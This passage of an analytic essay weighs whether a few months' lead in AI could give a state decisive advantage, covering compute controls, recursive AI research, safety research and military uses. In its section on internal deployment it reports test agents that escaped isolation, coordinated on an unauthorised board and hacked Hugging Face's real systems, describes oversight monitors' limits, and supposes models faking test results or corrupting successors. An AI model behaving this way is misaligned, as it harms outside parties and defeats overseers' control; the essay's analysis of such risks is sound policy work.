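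Smugglers have to physically move chips across borders. In December 2025 American prosecutors said they had broken up a network that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips in breach of US controls. A company can also rent chips in a third country without importing anything, which is harder for customs officers to stop.

### What protects a lead

According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, a racing state's two priorities are to slow its competitors and to avoid anything that slows its own work. Export controls are the main tool for slowing competitors. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has changed the rules several times. With fewer good chips, a rival can train fewer large models and run fewer copies of them. The controls don't affect chips the rival already has, and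 they give it a strong reason to build its own. They also can't stop ideas from spreading, which may help explain why Chinese models have stayed within months of the leaders.

A government can also restrict access to the models. According to the *Foreign Policy* article, as Minval reported it, Anthropic suspended worldwide access to its most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, in June 2026 to comply with sudden American export restrictions. Measures like this make distillation much harder, but they also cut off paying customers, including those in allied countries, whose money helps fund the next model. A company that keeps its best model secret from the start also loses that income, and outsiders cannot find the model's faults.

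The theft of weights calls for computer security. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, listed 38 ways to steal them and defined five levels of security by the attackers that each could probably stop:

1. amateurs;
2. professional hackers looking for easy targets;
3. criminal syndicates and the company's own insiders;
4. routine operations by leading state hacking services;
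5. top-priority operations by the most capable of those services.

A leader that fears a rival state needs at least the fourth level, and the fifth if its model is valuable enough for that state to make stealing it a national priority. The RAND researchers thought the fifth level would take years of further work and help from a government's security experts. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said its strengthened security covered criminal groups and most other attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or states that target the company specifically. That is roughly the third level. A company at that level might keep a four-month lead over its commercial competitors but lose it within days if a state's spies stole the model.

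### Whether the best model decides the contest

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding disputes the assumption behind all these measures, that what matters is who has the best model. He studied past industrial revolutions and concluded that the states that gained most had spread a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, through their whole economy, whether or not they had invented it. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but in Ding's account the United States became the stronger economic power because it had many more engineers who could put new machine tools to use in ordinary factories.

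The *Foreign Policy* article applies a similar idea to China. It accepts that Chinese models trail by some months, but argues that the Chinese government measures success by how widely people use AI. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach 70 per cent "penetration" by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Chinese companies installed 354,000 industrial robots in the latest year counted, more than the rest of the world combined. Free weights help Chinese models spread abroad. In mid-September 2026, Chinese models were seven of the nine most popular on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models.

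This evidence is mixed. According to the article, nobody is quite sure what "penetration" means. Most industrial robots don't run on advanced AI, and developers who use OpenRouter may care more about price than the average customer does. A factory in Guangdong, one of the article's examples, saves a little over $140,000 a year by using AI for quality control, which is useful but too little to affect the balance of power. Ding argued in 2023 that China was worse at spreading new technologies than at inventing them. The article shows that Beijing wants to win a contest over adoption, but that doesn't settle whether it also wants to reach superintelligence first, which matters more for predicting its response to the leader.

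Ding's history may also be a poor guide to powerful AI. Electricity took decades to change industry because owners had to rebuild their factories and train their workers. An AI that can act on its own for long periods could do some of that work itself, and if superintelligence could disable a rival's weapons, it would not need to spread through industry first. Ding's argument is much stronger for AI that still depends on people to use it. With such AI, two armies whose models were four months apart would probably differ less in the models themselves than in how many officers had learned to work with them.

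## Testing the case for using it first on AI research

At the current pace of progress, a four-month lead amounts to about 4.7 points on Epoch AI's index, which is probably too small a gap for one state to overpower another. The third premise is that the leader can turn the same four months into a much larger gap by using its best AI for AI research.

### How AI research could feed on itself

Suppose a laboratory wants to train its models more cheaply. A researcher describes the goal, and an AI writes a change to the training code, tests it in a small training run, reads the results and proposes what to try next. Hundreds of copies can do this at once with different ideas. The researchers put the changes that work into the next large training run. The resulting model writes better code and picks more promising experiments, so the laboratory lets it help build its successor by doing some of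 the work that people did last time.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford researcher Toby Ord lists several other versions of this loop. For example, AI could design better chips or rewrite the software that lets a model use tools. One trip round the loop might take years for chips and seconds for this software.

The intelligence explosion that I. J. Good expected might not happen, because improvements may get harder to find. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* explains that a feedback loop leads to acceleration only if each doubling takes less time than the one before.

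### Whether each doubling comes faster than the last

A simple model of AI research makes two assumptions. The first is that the AI's capability, A, grows as a power of R, all the research effort the laboratory has put in so far. This gives A = R^r, where a larger r means that the same percentage increase in effort raises capability more. The second is that once AI does the research, the effort added each month is proportional to A, because an AI that is twice as capable does twice as much research.

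To double A, the laboratory has to multiply its total effort by 2^(1/r). If r is 1.5, the multiplier is 1.59, so each doubling needs 1.59 times as much new effort as the last. But the AI that supplies the effort is now twice as capable, so the doubling takes only 1.59/2, or 0.79 times as long. If r is 0.7, each doubling needs 2.69 times as much new effort and takes 1.35 times as long. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r - 1) times as long as the one before, so doublings speed up if r is above 1, slow down if it is below 1, and take the same time if it is exactly 1.

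If the first doubling takes four months, the next few take this long:

| Doubling | Months if r = 1.5 | Months if r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Second | 3.2 | 5.4 |
| Third | 2.5 | 7.2 |
| Fourth | 2.0 | 9.8 |
| Fifth | 1.6 | 13.1 |
| All five | 13.3 | 39.5 |

Both laboratories end up with AI that is 32 times as capable, but the second needs three times as long. If r is 1.5, the doubling times add up to less than 20 months however many there are, so the equation gives infinite capability within 20 months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this. Something the equation leaves out would have to stop the growth first.

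Estimates of r differ. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argues from empirical evidence that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns if AI automated AI research, which would put r above 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates r from two growth rates. It assumes that laboratories need only a third as much computing power each year to reach a given level of capability, and that research effort triples each year. Efficiency and research effort therefore grow equally fast, which puts r at 1, the dividing line. A small error in either growth rate would move r above or below it.

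It is also somewhat unclear what A measures. The second assumption is easiest to defend if A is efficiency, because a laboratory whose AI needs half as many chips can run twice as many copies. Ord points out that this describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in its intelligence. He considers it a lower bound, since the same AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

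### What the equation leaves out

The most important omission is computing power. AI researchers may produce ten times as many ideas, but they still have to test them on the laboratory's chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent 90 per cent of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and only 10 per cent on final training runs. If extra thinking can't replace experiments, more AI researchers will only make the queue for the chips longer. Two economists tried to measure how well thinking can replace experiments, but their results were inconclusive.

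People can hold up the work as well. Suppose that writing code takes half the time of a project. An AI that writes it instantly makes the project twice as fast, and no further improvement in coding will help. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. To make research five times as fast, a laboratory has to cut the total time, including experiments and meetings, to a fifth. Human review of the code Claude writes has already become the constraint at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

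AI may also be good at improving only some parts of a model's training. If training has two necessary parts that each use half the computing power, and AI almost eliminates the computing power needed for one of them, the total falls by almost half and then stops falling. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making an existing calculation run faster. New model designs are harder to check.

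Ord adds a limit that he thinks other researchers have neglected, which is the time each loop takes. In the equation, every small improvement speeds up research immediately, but in a laboratory it helps only after someone has built it into a new system and put that system to work. If each loop takes a fixed time, the laboratory can complete only a finite number by any given date, and each adds a finite amount. Progress can still be faster than exponential, but capability can't become infinite by a fixed date. That would require the loops to shorten very quickly towards zero, for instance from two years to one year to six months and so on, which Ord thinks highly unlikely.

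He finds it quite plausible that progress would instead speed up while AI replaces the slow human steps, then settle at a much faster but steady rate. Eventually it would level off near some ceiling, such as the limit set by silicon chips or the available training data. This would still be an extraordinary change, and even the middle stage would make a short lead matter much more.

### What happens to a four-month lead

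Suppose AI research makes the leader's progress five times as fast. The rival follows the same path and reaches the same speed four months later. All figures in the table are in months of progress at the old pace.

| Months since the leader sped up | Leader's further progress | Rival's further progress | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| 3 | 15 | 3 | 16 |
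| 4 | 20 | 4 | 20 |
| 6 | 30 | 14 | 20 |

The rival is still four months behind, but the leader now makes as much progress in four months as it would have made in 20 at the old pace. On Epoch AI's index, the gap has grown from 4.7 points to about 23. For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If the speed-up is this large, the third premise is correct about the capability gap, though the lead in calendar time hasn't grown.

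The result depends on the rival taking four months to speed up. If it copies the leader's use of AI for research after only one month, the gap stops growing at 8 months' worth of progress. The rival is then also moving five times as fast, so it needs only 1.6 months to reach the leader's present position, and the lead in calendar time has shrunk by more than half. The period of fast research also makes the leader's model weights more valuable to a thief, because one file now contains many months of work.

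The leader might try to gain more by taking computing power from its customers. Suppose it has been splitting its chips equally between customers and research, and now uses them all for research. Its research then has twice the computing power but no more researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If computing power accounts for the other two-thirds, and each input contributes in proportion to what the laboratory spends on it, doubling the computing power raises research effort by about 60 per cent (2^(2/3) is 1.59). Each month, the leader would then gain on its rival by at most about 0.6 months' worth of progress at the old pace.

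In exchange, the leader would lose its revenue from customers. The world's stock of AI chips doubles about every seven months, according to another estimate that Cunningham and colleagues use. If the leader could no longer afford new chips, a rival whose stock kept growing at that rate would match the leader's extra research chips in seven months. Laboratories get most of their money from investors, so the leader might be able to keep buying chips if its investors believed in the plan. A government could remove the problem altogether by paying for the chips.

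The 23-point gap might also matter less than it seems. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI to improve AI, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the world. They think narrow capabilities are more likely to accelerate first, especially in software, mathematics and other fields where a computer can check the answer. The leader could then be far ahead at writing efficient training code but only slightly ahead at planning a military operation. Progress in narrow capabilities could also improve broad ones, for example if the AI discovered how to learn from much less data, but this is a separate step that might take time.

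If progress levels off near a ceiling, the gap closes again, because the leader stops improving and the rival reaches the same level four months later. A leader with more chips might still keep some advantage. But the large gap lasts only for the fast period and a few months after it, so a leader that wants permanent security has to use its AI to get it before the gap closes.

### How much of the research AI already does

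In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of the company's AI research Claude carries out. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026), the company collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026, including messages between staff, and sorted them into several hundred types. Claude investigated how staff had done each type of task and how much AI had contributed. A separate Claude model then rated the work on Epoch AI's six-level scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

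Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborates on more than 90 per cent of the work, meaning it can do large parts of a task under close direction. It is not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

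This is a steep rise for six months, but the AI rated its own work. The index also measures who does the work rather than how much faster it gets done. If Claude takes over a quarter of the tasks but those tasks weren't slowing the laboratory down, progress may hardly speed up.

OpenAI made a similar claim on 6 September 2026, when *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that people had to step in during more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. A system that needs this much help can still be very useful, but it can't improve AI without people. OpenAI hopes to have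 an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Most estimates of how much AI speeds up researchers come from asking them. Technical workers whom METR surveyed in early 2026 thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. People aren't very good at judging this. In a METR experiment with experienced programmers in early 2025, AI slowed them down. The tools have improved a great deal since then, and Cunningham and colleagues consider the upward trend clear even though the size of the effect is hard to interpret.

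Tests of AI working alone also give mixed results. The newest models that Cunningham and colleagues reviewed generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to optimise a piece of software, but often failed at complex debugging. Anthropic compared Claude with human researchers at choosing what to do next in AI research. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, against 50 per cent for the models of 2025. This is some evidence that AI can do more than carry out other people's ideas.

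### Whether the loop is strong enough

Cunningham and colleagues have made the most direct attempt to work out whether all this is enough for progress to sustain its own acceleration, with no growth in staff or computing power. They measure capability with Epoch AI's index. In their data, a rise of one point corresponds to a gain of roughly 15 per cent in training efficiency. They also estimate that efficiency grows in step with research effort. So if one extra point makes research at least 15 per cent more productive, it leads to at least one further point, and progress speeds up by itself. If the gain is smaller, the effect of each improvement fades.

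They then estimate the actual gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and when the older model came out there was no conclusive evidence that AI helped engineers at all. If AI now makes research four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported, the gain is about 9 per cent a point (1.09 to the sixteenth power is about 4). Productivity would have had to rise about tenfold over those 16 points to reach the threshold, so the loop has around 60 per cent of the strength it needs.

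Cunningham and colleagues think even 9 per cent is very likely too high, because staff tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and their labour is only one of the things research needs. But the threshold is also uncertain. Anson Ho of Epoch AI has estimated that efficiency improves tenfold a year, not threefold. With his figure and everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, and a gain of 9 per cent would exceed it. The result is a reasonable best guess from poor data, and doesn't prove that an intelligence explosion is far away.

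The loop is also getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. A company would be unlikely to do this without some benefit. An average since February 2025 could therefore understate the gain from the latest models.

However, Anthropic has found no sustained twofold acceleration, let alone the fivefold one in the running example. Forecasters whom METR surveyed in August 2025 were also doubtful. The median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that growth in effective computing power (chips multiplied by the efficiency of training) would triple by 2029, and the median forecaster with a strong record gave 8 per cent. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI able to build its own successor without help would exist by the end of 2028. These forecasts are compatible,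 since an AI might be able to do all the research and still have to wait for chips.

The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes a future between a stall and a full explosion, in which people still choose the direction but a company of 100 can do the work of 10,000 or more. Anthropic thinks it is on this path. A leader in this position would gain a good deal from using its AI for research first, but how much its lead grew would depend on whether it had enough chips to support that much work.

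### The costs of keeping the best model inside

A model that only its developer uses gets less outside scrutiny, so faults that the developer's staff miss may go unnoticed. Anthropic plans to place outside evaluators inside the company, with access to systems and data comparable to employees', according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. This should help, particularly if the evaluators are allowed to publish what they find. But a few evaluators will see far fewer situations than millions of users would.

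Faults can also spread from one generation of models to the next. Suppose a model has learned to make its test results look better than they are, and its developers use it to write the tests for its successor. The successor may then pass with the same fault, and each further generation makes the origin harder to trace. Ord considers a worse case, in which a single unaligned AI deliberately corrupts every AI that comes after it. He also worries about larger jumps between releases. If the models in between are never released, society can't learn from the harm they would have done while AI was still fairly weak.

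The amount of work also makes supervision difficult. Mint reported that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026. A monitoring system checked every action before it happened and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in a month. A second system reviewed the agents' work afterwards and picked out roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated checks. Staff looked at about 50 of them. AI therefore does most of the supervision. The low rate of blocked actions may mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses bad behaviour.

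An incident in July 2026 showed how this can go wrong. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, and between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

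METR published its investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), on 26 August. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, though OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. Around 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring system worked, and were less interested in stealing the answers.

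No human had ordered the attack, so under the definitions used here it was loss of control rather than misuse. It also happened in a hacking test, where the agents had instructions to break into things, and agents that improve training code have less reason to attack anyone. But two of the failures involved could occur in any large research programme. The barriers between the agents didn't hold, and the company took a week after the attack ended to realise what had happened. A laboratory working at five times its old pace would make five weeks' worth of progress in that time.

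The incident also slowed OpenAI, which paused some of its training for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks is more than a tenth of a four-month lead. A leader that cuts back on supervision to go faster may lose time when something goes wrong, unless it carries on anyway, which would be much more dangerous.

### Using the lead for safety research first

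Supporters of going first can answer that the same AI labour could make AI safer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, give two reasons why alignment research may need the most advanced models. The first is that researchers have to study powerful AI to learn how to align it, since results from weaker models may not carry over. The second is that a sufficiently capable AI can do alignment research itself. OpenAI once planned to build a roughly human-level automated researcher and use it to align more powerful systems, and Google DeepMind also hopes AI will help people oversee AI. If this is right, a laboratory that stays behind out of caution will have worse tools for making AI safe.

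In the running example, the leader is four months ahead. Once both sides have reached the fast pace, it could stop all other work and put every agent on safety for four months before the rival caught up. Or it could move a fifth of its research effort to safety. Its progress would fall from five times the old pace to four, assuming that progress is proportional to effort, and the rival would need 20 months to close the gap. Either way, the leader could spend four months of the whole laboratory's effort on safety before losing its lead. If AI also makes safety research five times as fast, that effort would equal 20 months of work at the old pace. The safety work in Aschenbrenner's six-month delay would then take about five weeks.

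This is a good argument for using powerful AI on safety research before anything else. It supports going first only if safety research speeds up about as much as the rest of AI research, and there are reasons to doubt that it will. A computer can confirm within hours that an AI has made training cheaper. But a person may have to judge the evidence that an AI has made its successor honest, and the AI that supplied the evidence may share the fault it was looking for. Ord thinks that AI research by AI would probably speed up the processes that create risks more than those that reduce them. Company managers and legislators also need time to decide what to do, and more AI researchers won't give it to them.

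Suppose that AI makes capability research five times as fast but safety research only twice as fast. A laboratory that had put 6 per cent of its effort into safety would have to raise that to about 14 per cent just to keep safety from falling further behind. Anthropic's figures are in this range, though they measure computing power and not effort. Mint reports that in one week in July 2026, safety work received about 6 per cent of the computing power the company used for AI research, and about 12 per cent of the part that AI agents used for their own research. IT之家 notes that safety research often needs less computing power than training a large model, so safety's share of the total effort may be higher.

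A leader can also promise to put safety first and then change its mind when a rival gets closer. OpenAI committed 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured to the team meant to build the automated alignment researcher. According to press reports that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite, the team never received it, and OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024.

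## Testing the case for using it first for military purposes

The fourth premise is that military use turns the lead into security. AI research might open a large capability gap, but the gap would probably not last long, so the leader would have to turn it into security quickly.

A military advantage is useful if it helps a state do what it can already do, but faster, more cheaply or with fewer losses. It is decisive if it lets the state force its will on its strongest rival without suffering unacceptable damage. A useful advantage is a good reason for an army to buy AI, but the advantage would have to be much closer to decisive to justify a race that may frighten other nuclear powers.

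### The Gulf War comparison

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, with about as many troops, tanks and guns as the American-led coalition, and plenty of time to dig in. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technology such as guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and better tank sights.

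Aschenbrenner predicts a century of military progress in less than a decade, which is at least ten times the old pace. At exactly ten times, a lead of two or three years would equal the coalition's 20-to-30-year lead in the Gulf War. A one-year lead would equal ten years, and the four-month lead in the running example would equal a little over three. A three-year lead, roughly the difference between 1988 and 1991 equipment, would not have won the war in 100 hours. Aschenbrenner thinks a few months could be enough only if an intelligence explosion speeds up progress even more.

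Besides better designs, the coalition also had weapons already in service and crews who had trained with them for years, and its aircraft bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks before the ground attack. The military analyst Stephen Biddle argued in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) that coalition technology was so devastating partly because Iraqi troops made serious mistakes, such as failing to prepare their positions properly. A more skilful army with the same equipment would have lost fewer tanks. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, and even after this defeat Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years.

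The comparison is also weak because it involves a much larger gap than the one in the running example. Iraq's army was decades behind the coalition's, but the rival in the example will have the leader's present AI in four months. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain the problem with numbered capability levels. An AI at level 30 might let its holder dominate a rival whose AI is at level 15, but it does not follow that it would do so against a rival at level 29, or that any single step up the scale is decisive.

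Two political scientists doubt the case more broadly. James Fearon, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), argues that AI is unlikely to end any state's vulnerability to nuclear attack. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay for the research centre Perry World House, Weisiger (2025) expects real military benefits but only small first-mover advantages, because enemies at war have strong reasons to adapt.

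### Breaking into computer networks

Hacking is the fastest way to turn a better model into a military effect, since it needs no new factories. Britain's AISI tests models' hacking ability on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model tries to take over. It built one range, The Last Ones, around a 32-step attack because separate hacking puzzles do not show whether a model can link dozens of steps together. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the model starts without a password and must get through about 20 computers in four parts of a company's network.

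In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) said that defenders were losing their promised head start faster than expected. In later AISI tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10.

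AISI then spent five months building and securing a much harder range called Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no planted way in. On 1 December 2026 the institute published the results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

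Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that the median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in earlier ranges.

The test differed from an attack on an army. Automatic protection was running, but nobody was defending the network. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal systems from the start, and an important Windows protection was off. The network had no cloud services or real users. The models only had to recover a scrambled copy of one administrator's password. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the results do not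 prove AI can reliably breach any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team.

AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, which matters much more for a criminal who rents access than for a state that holds the model and can disable the safeguards itself. The same models could do better with a larger budget or a human guide, and AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

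An armed force that wants to blind an enemy's radar needs more than a good hacking model. It has to learn which computers run the radar, get into networks that have no connection to the outside, and stay hidden until the day of the attack. Its aircraft then have to arrive before the enemy repairs the system. Weisiger points out that an AI has no reliable way to cross an *air gap*, the physical separation of a network from all others. The Stuxnet malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges did cross one, but a person had to carry it in, probably on a memory stick. Weisiger adds that cyberattacks have not disabled Ukrainian society, even though Russia has had every reason to use all its cyber weapons.

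Better hacking may even make generals more cautious. Fearon reasons that if both sides can penetrate each other's military systems, neither can be sure its own will work when needed, which makes it riskier to start a complex operation. He concedes that the result would be very different if only one side could do this. A state that could find every intruder in its own networks while disabling its enemy's communications would have a large advantage in conventional war, at least for a short time.

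The strongest current evidence for the fourth premise is that models went from failing a hard test to passing it every time within one generation. But the advantage may be brief. Open-weight models may have comparable hacking skills in 2027, according to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*.

### Finding targets and planning operations

Armed forces collect far more satellite pictures, intercepted messages and drone video than their analysts can study. An AI that sorts this material can find a missile launcher before it moves. The AI can also compare plans, draft orders and track supplies.

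In December 2025, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website that gives its staff commercial AI models for unclassified work. It began with Google's Gemini and later added other companies' models. Most of this work is ordinary office work, such as summarising documents and writing drafts. The website may save a lot of time, but the number of people who use it is very weak evidence of how well the forces would fight.

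In February 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that American forces had used Claude, through the software company Palantir, in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Claude's role in the raid remains unclear. The newspaper later reported that the American command in the Middle East used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles during the strikes on Iran, while Anthropic and the Pentagon were disputing limits on such use. According to the *Washington Post*, a targeting system that included Claude suggested hundreds of targets with their coordinates and ranked them by importance.

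These reports show that commanders find the models useful enough to use in a war, but they can't show how much difference the models made, because nobody outside the military knows how the same operations would have gone without them. The United States was also already much stronger than Venezuela and Iran, neither of which had nuclear weapons. The Venezuelan raid needed more than 150 aircraft and months of preparation.

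An army that uses AI to find targets still needs satellites to take the pictures and missiles to hit the targets. If it can identify 1,000 targets a day but has only 3,000 suitable missiles, it will run out in three days if it fires one at each. People also have to check that a building listed as a barracks is still one, and an enemy can build decoys or move its equipment at random.

A very good AI might find the best military gamble available, but that gamble could still fail. Weisiger illustrates this limit of better planning with the German conquest of France in 1940. The German plan depended on deceiving the French and British about where the main attack would come. If they had understood the plan sooner, they could have cut off and surrounded the attackers.

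Fearon gives a more worrying case, in which China gets much better targeting first and uses it to disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. This could decide a local war without letting either power dominate the other. American forces could protect themselves by spreading out and moving their launchers, but only if they had time before the attack.

### Building drones and inventing weapons

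Drones that choose and attack targets by themselves could act faster than human pilots, and would keep working when an enemy jams their radio links. Fearon says early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine slow Russian advances. He expects AI to bring similar gains to the first armies that learn to use it well, though mostly in fights with non-nuclear states or over territory that a nuclear state does not consider vital.

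Weisiger draws a different lesson from Ukraine, where each improvement in drones has led the other side to jam their signals or hang nets over roads. Drones are also destroyed quickly and in large numbers, so an army's strength depends on how fast it can replace them. A four-month lead in software does not by itself give an army more motors, batteries or explosives. Fearon suspects that better surveillance and firepower will help defenders more than attackers, because attackers have to cross open ground. That could make the leading country safer from invasion without helping it conquer anyone.

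AI might bring larger gains by inventing new weapons. Suppose designing a new missile takes 24 months, testing it takes 12, and manufacturing useful numbers and training crews takes 36. If AI makes design ten times as fast but leaves the rest unchanged, the total falls from 72 months to about 50. The leader would get the missile nearly two years sooner than without AI, but a rival that is four months behind in AI and has an equally good arms industry would have its own about four months later.

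Fearon describes the later stages as thousands of small decisions by people who disagree and know things that others do not. Managers choose suppliers and set up production, and officers decide which unit gets the weapon and how it should fight. He concludes that the greatest military benefit may go to the state that uses AI to make its arms industry more efficient. Doing so depends on politics and organisation as well as having the best model.

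### Defeating a nuclear deterrent

A state with nuclear weapons can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, whose population is 7 per cent of America's and whose economy is tiny by comparison. The United States has thousands more warheads, yet it cannot safely invade, because a few surviving North Korean missiles could do terrible damage. Economic growth from AI wouldn't remove this kind of threat. A leader would have to destroy nearly all of the rival's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack, or stop nearly all of those that the rival launched.

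Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could do both. He imagines better sensors that find even the quietest submarines, and millions of mouse-sized drones that sneak up on missile launchers and sabotage them. Robot factories could also build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

An invented example shows how demanding the first task is. A rival has ten missile submarines at sea, each carrying 80 warheads. The leader's AI has a 95 per cent chance of finding each submarine, independently of the others, and the leader's navy destroys every submarine the AI finds. The chance of destroying all ten is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 per cent.

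| Submarines missed | Probability | Warheads that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.9% | 0 |
| 1 | 31.5% | 80 |
| 2 | 7.5% | 160 |
| 3 or more | 1.2% | 240 or more |

On average the leader misses half a submarine, which means 40 surviving warheads. This average is a little misleading, because either the attack destroys all ten submarines or at least 80 warheads survive. To be 99 per cent sure of destroying all ten, the leader would need a 99.9 per cent chance of finding each one. If the detection rate stays at its original level and the navy destroys only 95 per cent of the submarines that the AI finds, the chance of destroying all ten falls to about 36 per cent.

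The result also depends on the assumption that the submarines are detected independently. Suppose all ten make the same faint noise, and a new sensor either detects it or doesn't. There is then a 95 per cent chance of finding all ten and a 5 per cent chance that all 800 warheads survive. The expected number of surviving warheads is still 40. A leader might find the 95 per cent chance tempting, which is one reason a sudden breakthrough in sensors would be dangerous even if the sensors were not reliable.

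A real attack would also have to deal with bombers, truck-mounted missiles and hidden stores of warheads. Fearon's main objection is that thousands of steps would have to go right the first time, and nobody can rehearse the whole attack. An AI could run simulations, but it would have no real cases to check them against. Edward Geist, whose work Fearon cites, goes further and argues that combining all the sensor data may be impossible in practice, even for a quantum computer. The rival could make the task even harder by adding decoys.

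Hacking the rival's command network looks easier, but Fearon expects the effect to be temporary, so the leader would still have to destroy the rival's weapons or overthrow its government before the network recovered. The rival can also separate its command systems more strictly from other networks, protect radio messages with random codes printed on paper, and make its movements impossible for an AI to predict by randomising them, for example by having a submarine captain toss a coin to decide where to go next.

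A rival facing a good missile shield can build missiles that change course unpredictably, or deliver its weapons without missiles. Russia's worries about American missile defence appear to have contributed to its development of Poseidon, a very long-range, nuclear-powered torpedo. Fearon points out that smugglers get huge quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them, and asks why a desperate state could not do the same with small nuclear devices.

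These countermeasures are a good reason to doubt that a four-month lead could defeat a well-prepared nuclear power. But they take time to put in place, and a state that waited until it saw its rival's superintelligence might not be able to hide enough weapons before the attack. The countermeasures would also make the world more dangerous. A leading state that built a missile shield would not obviously be safer, because it might then have to search every container ship for a bomb.

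### The American nuclear monopoly

Only the United States had nuclear weapons from the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. Its four-year lead was longer than the one to three years that Aschenbrenner thinks could be decisive.

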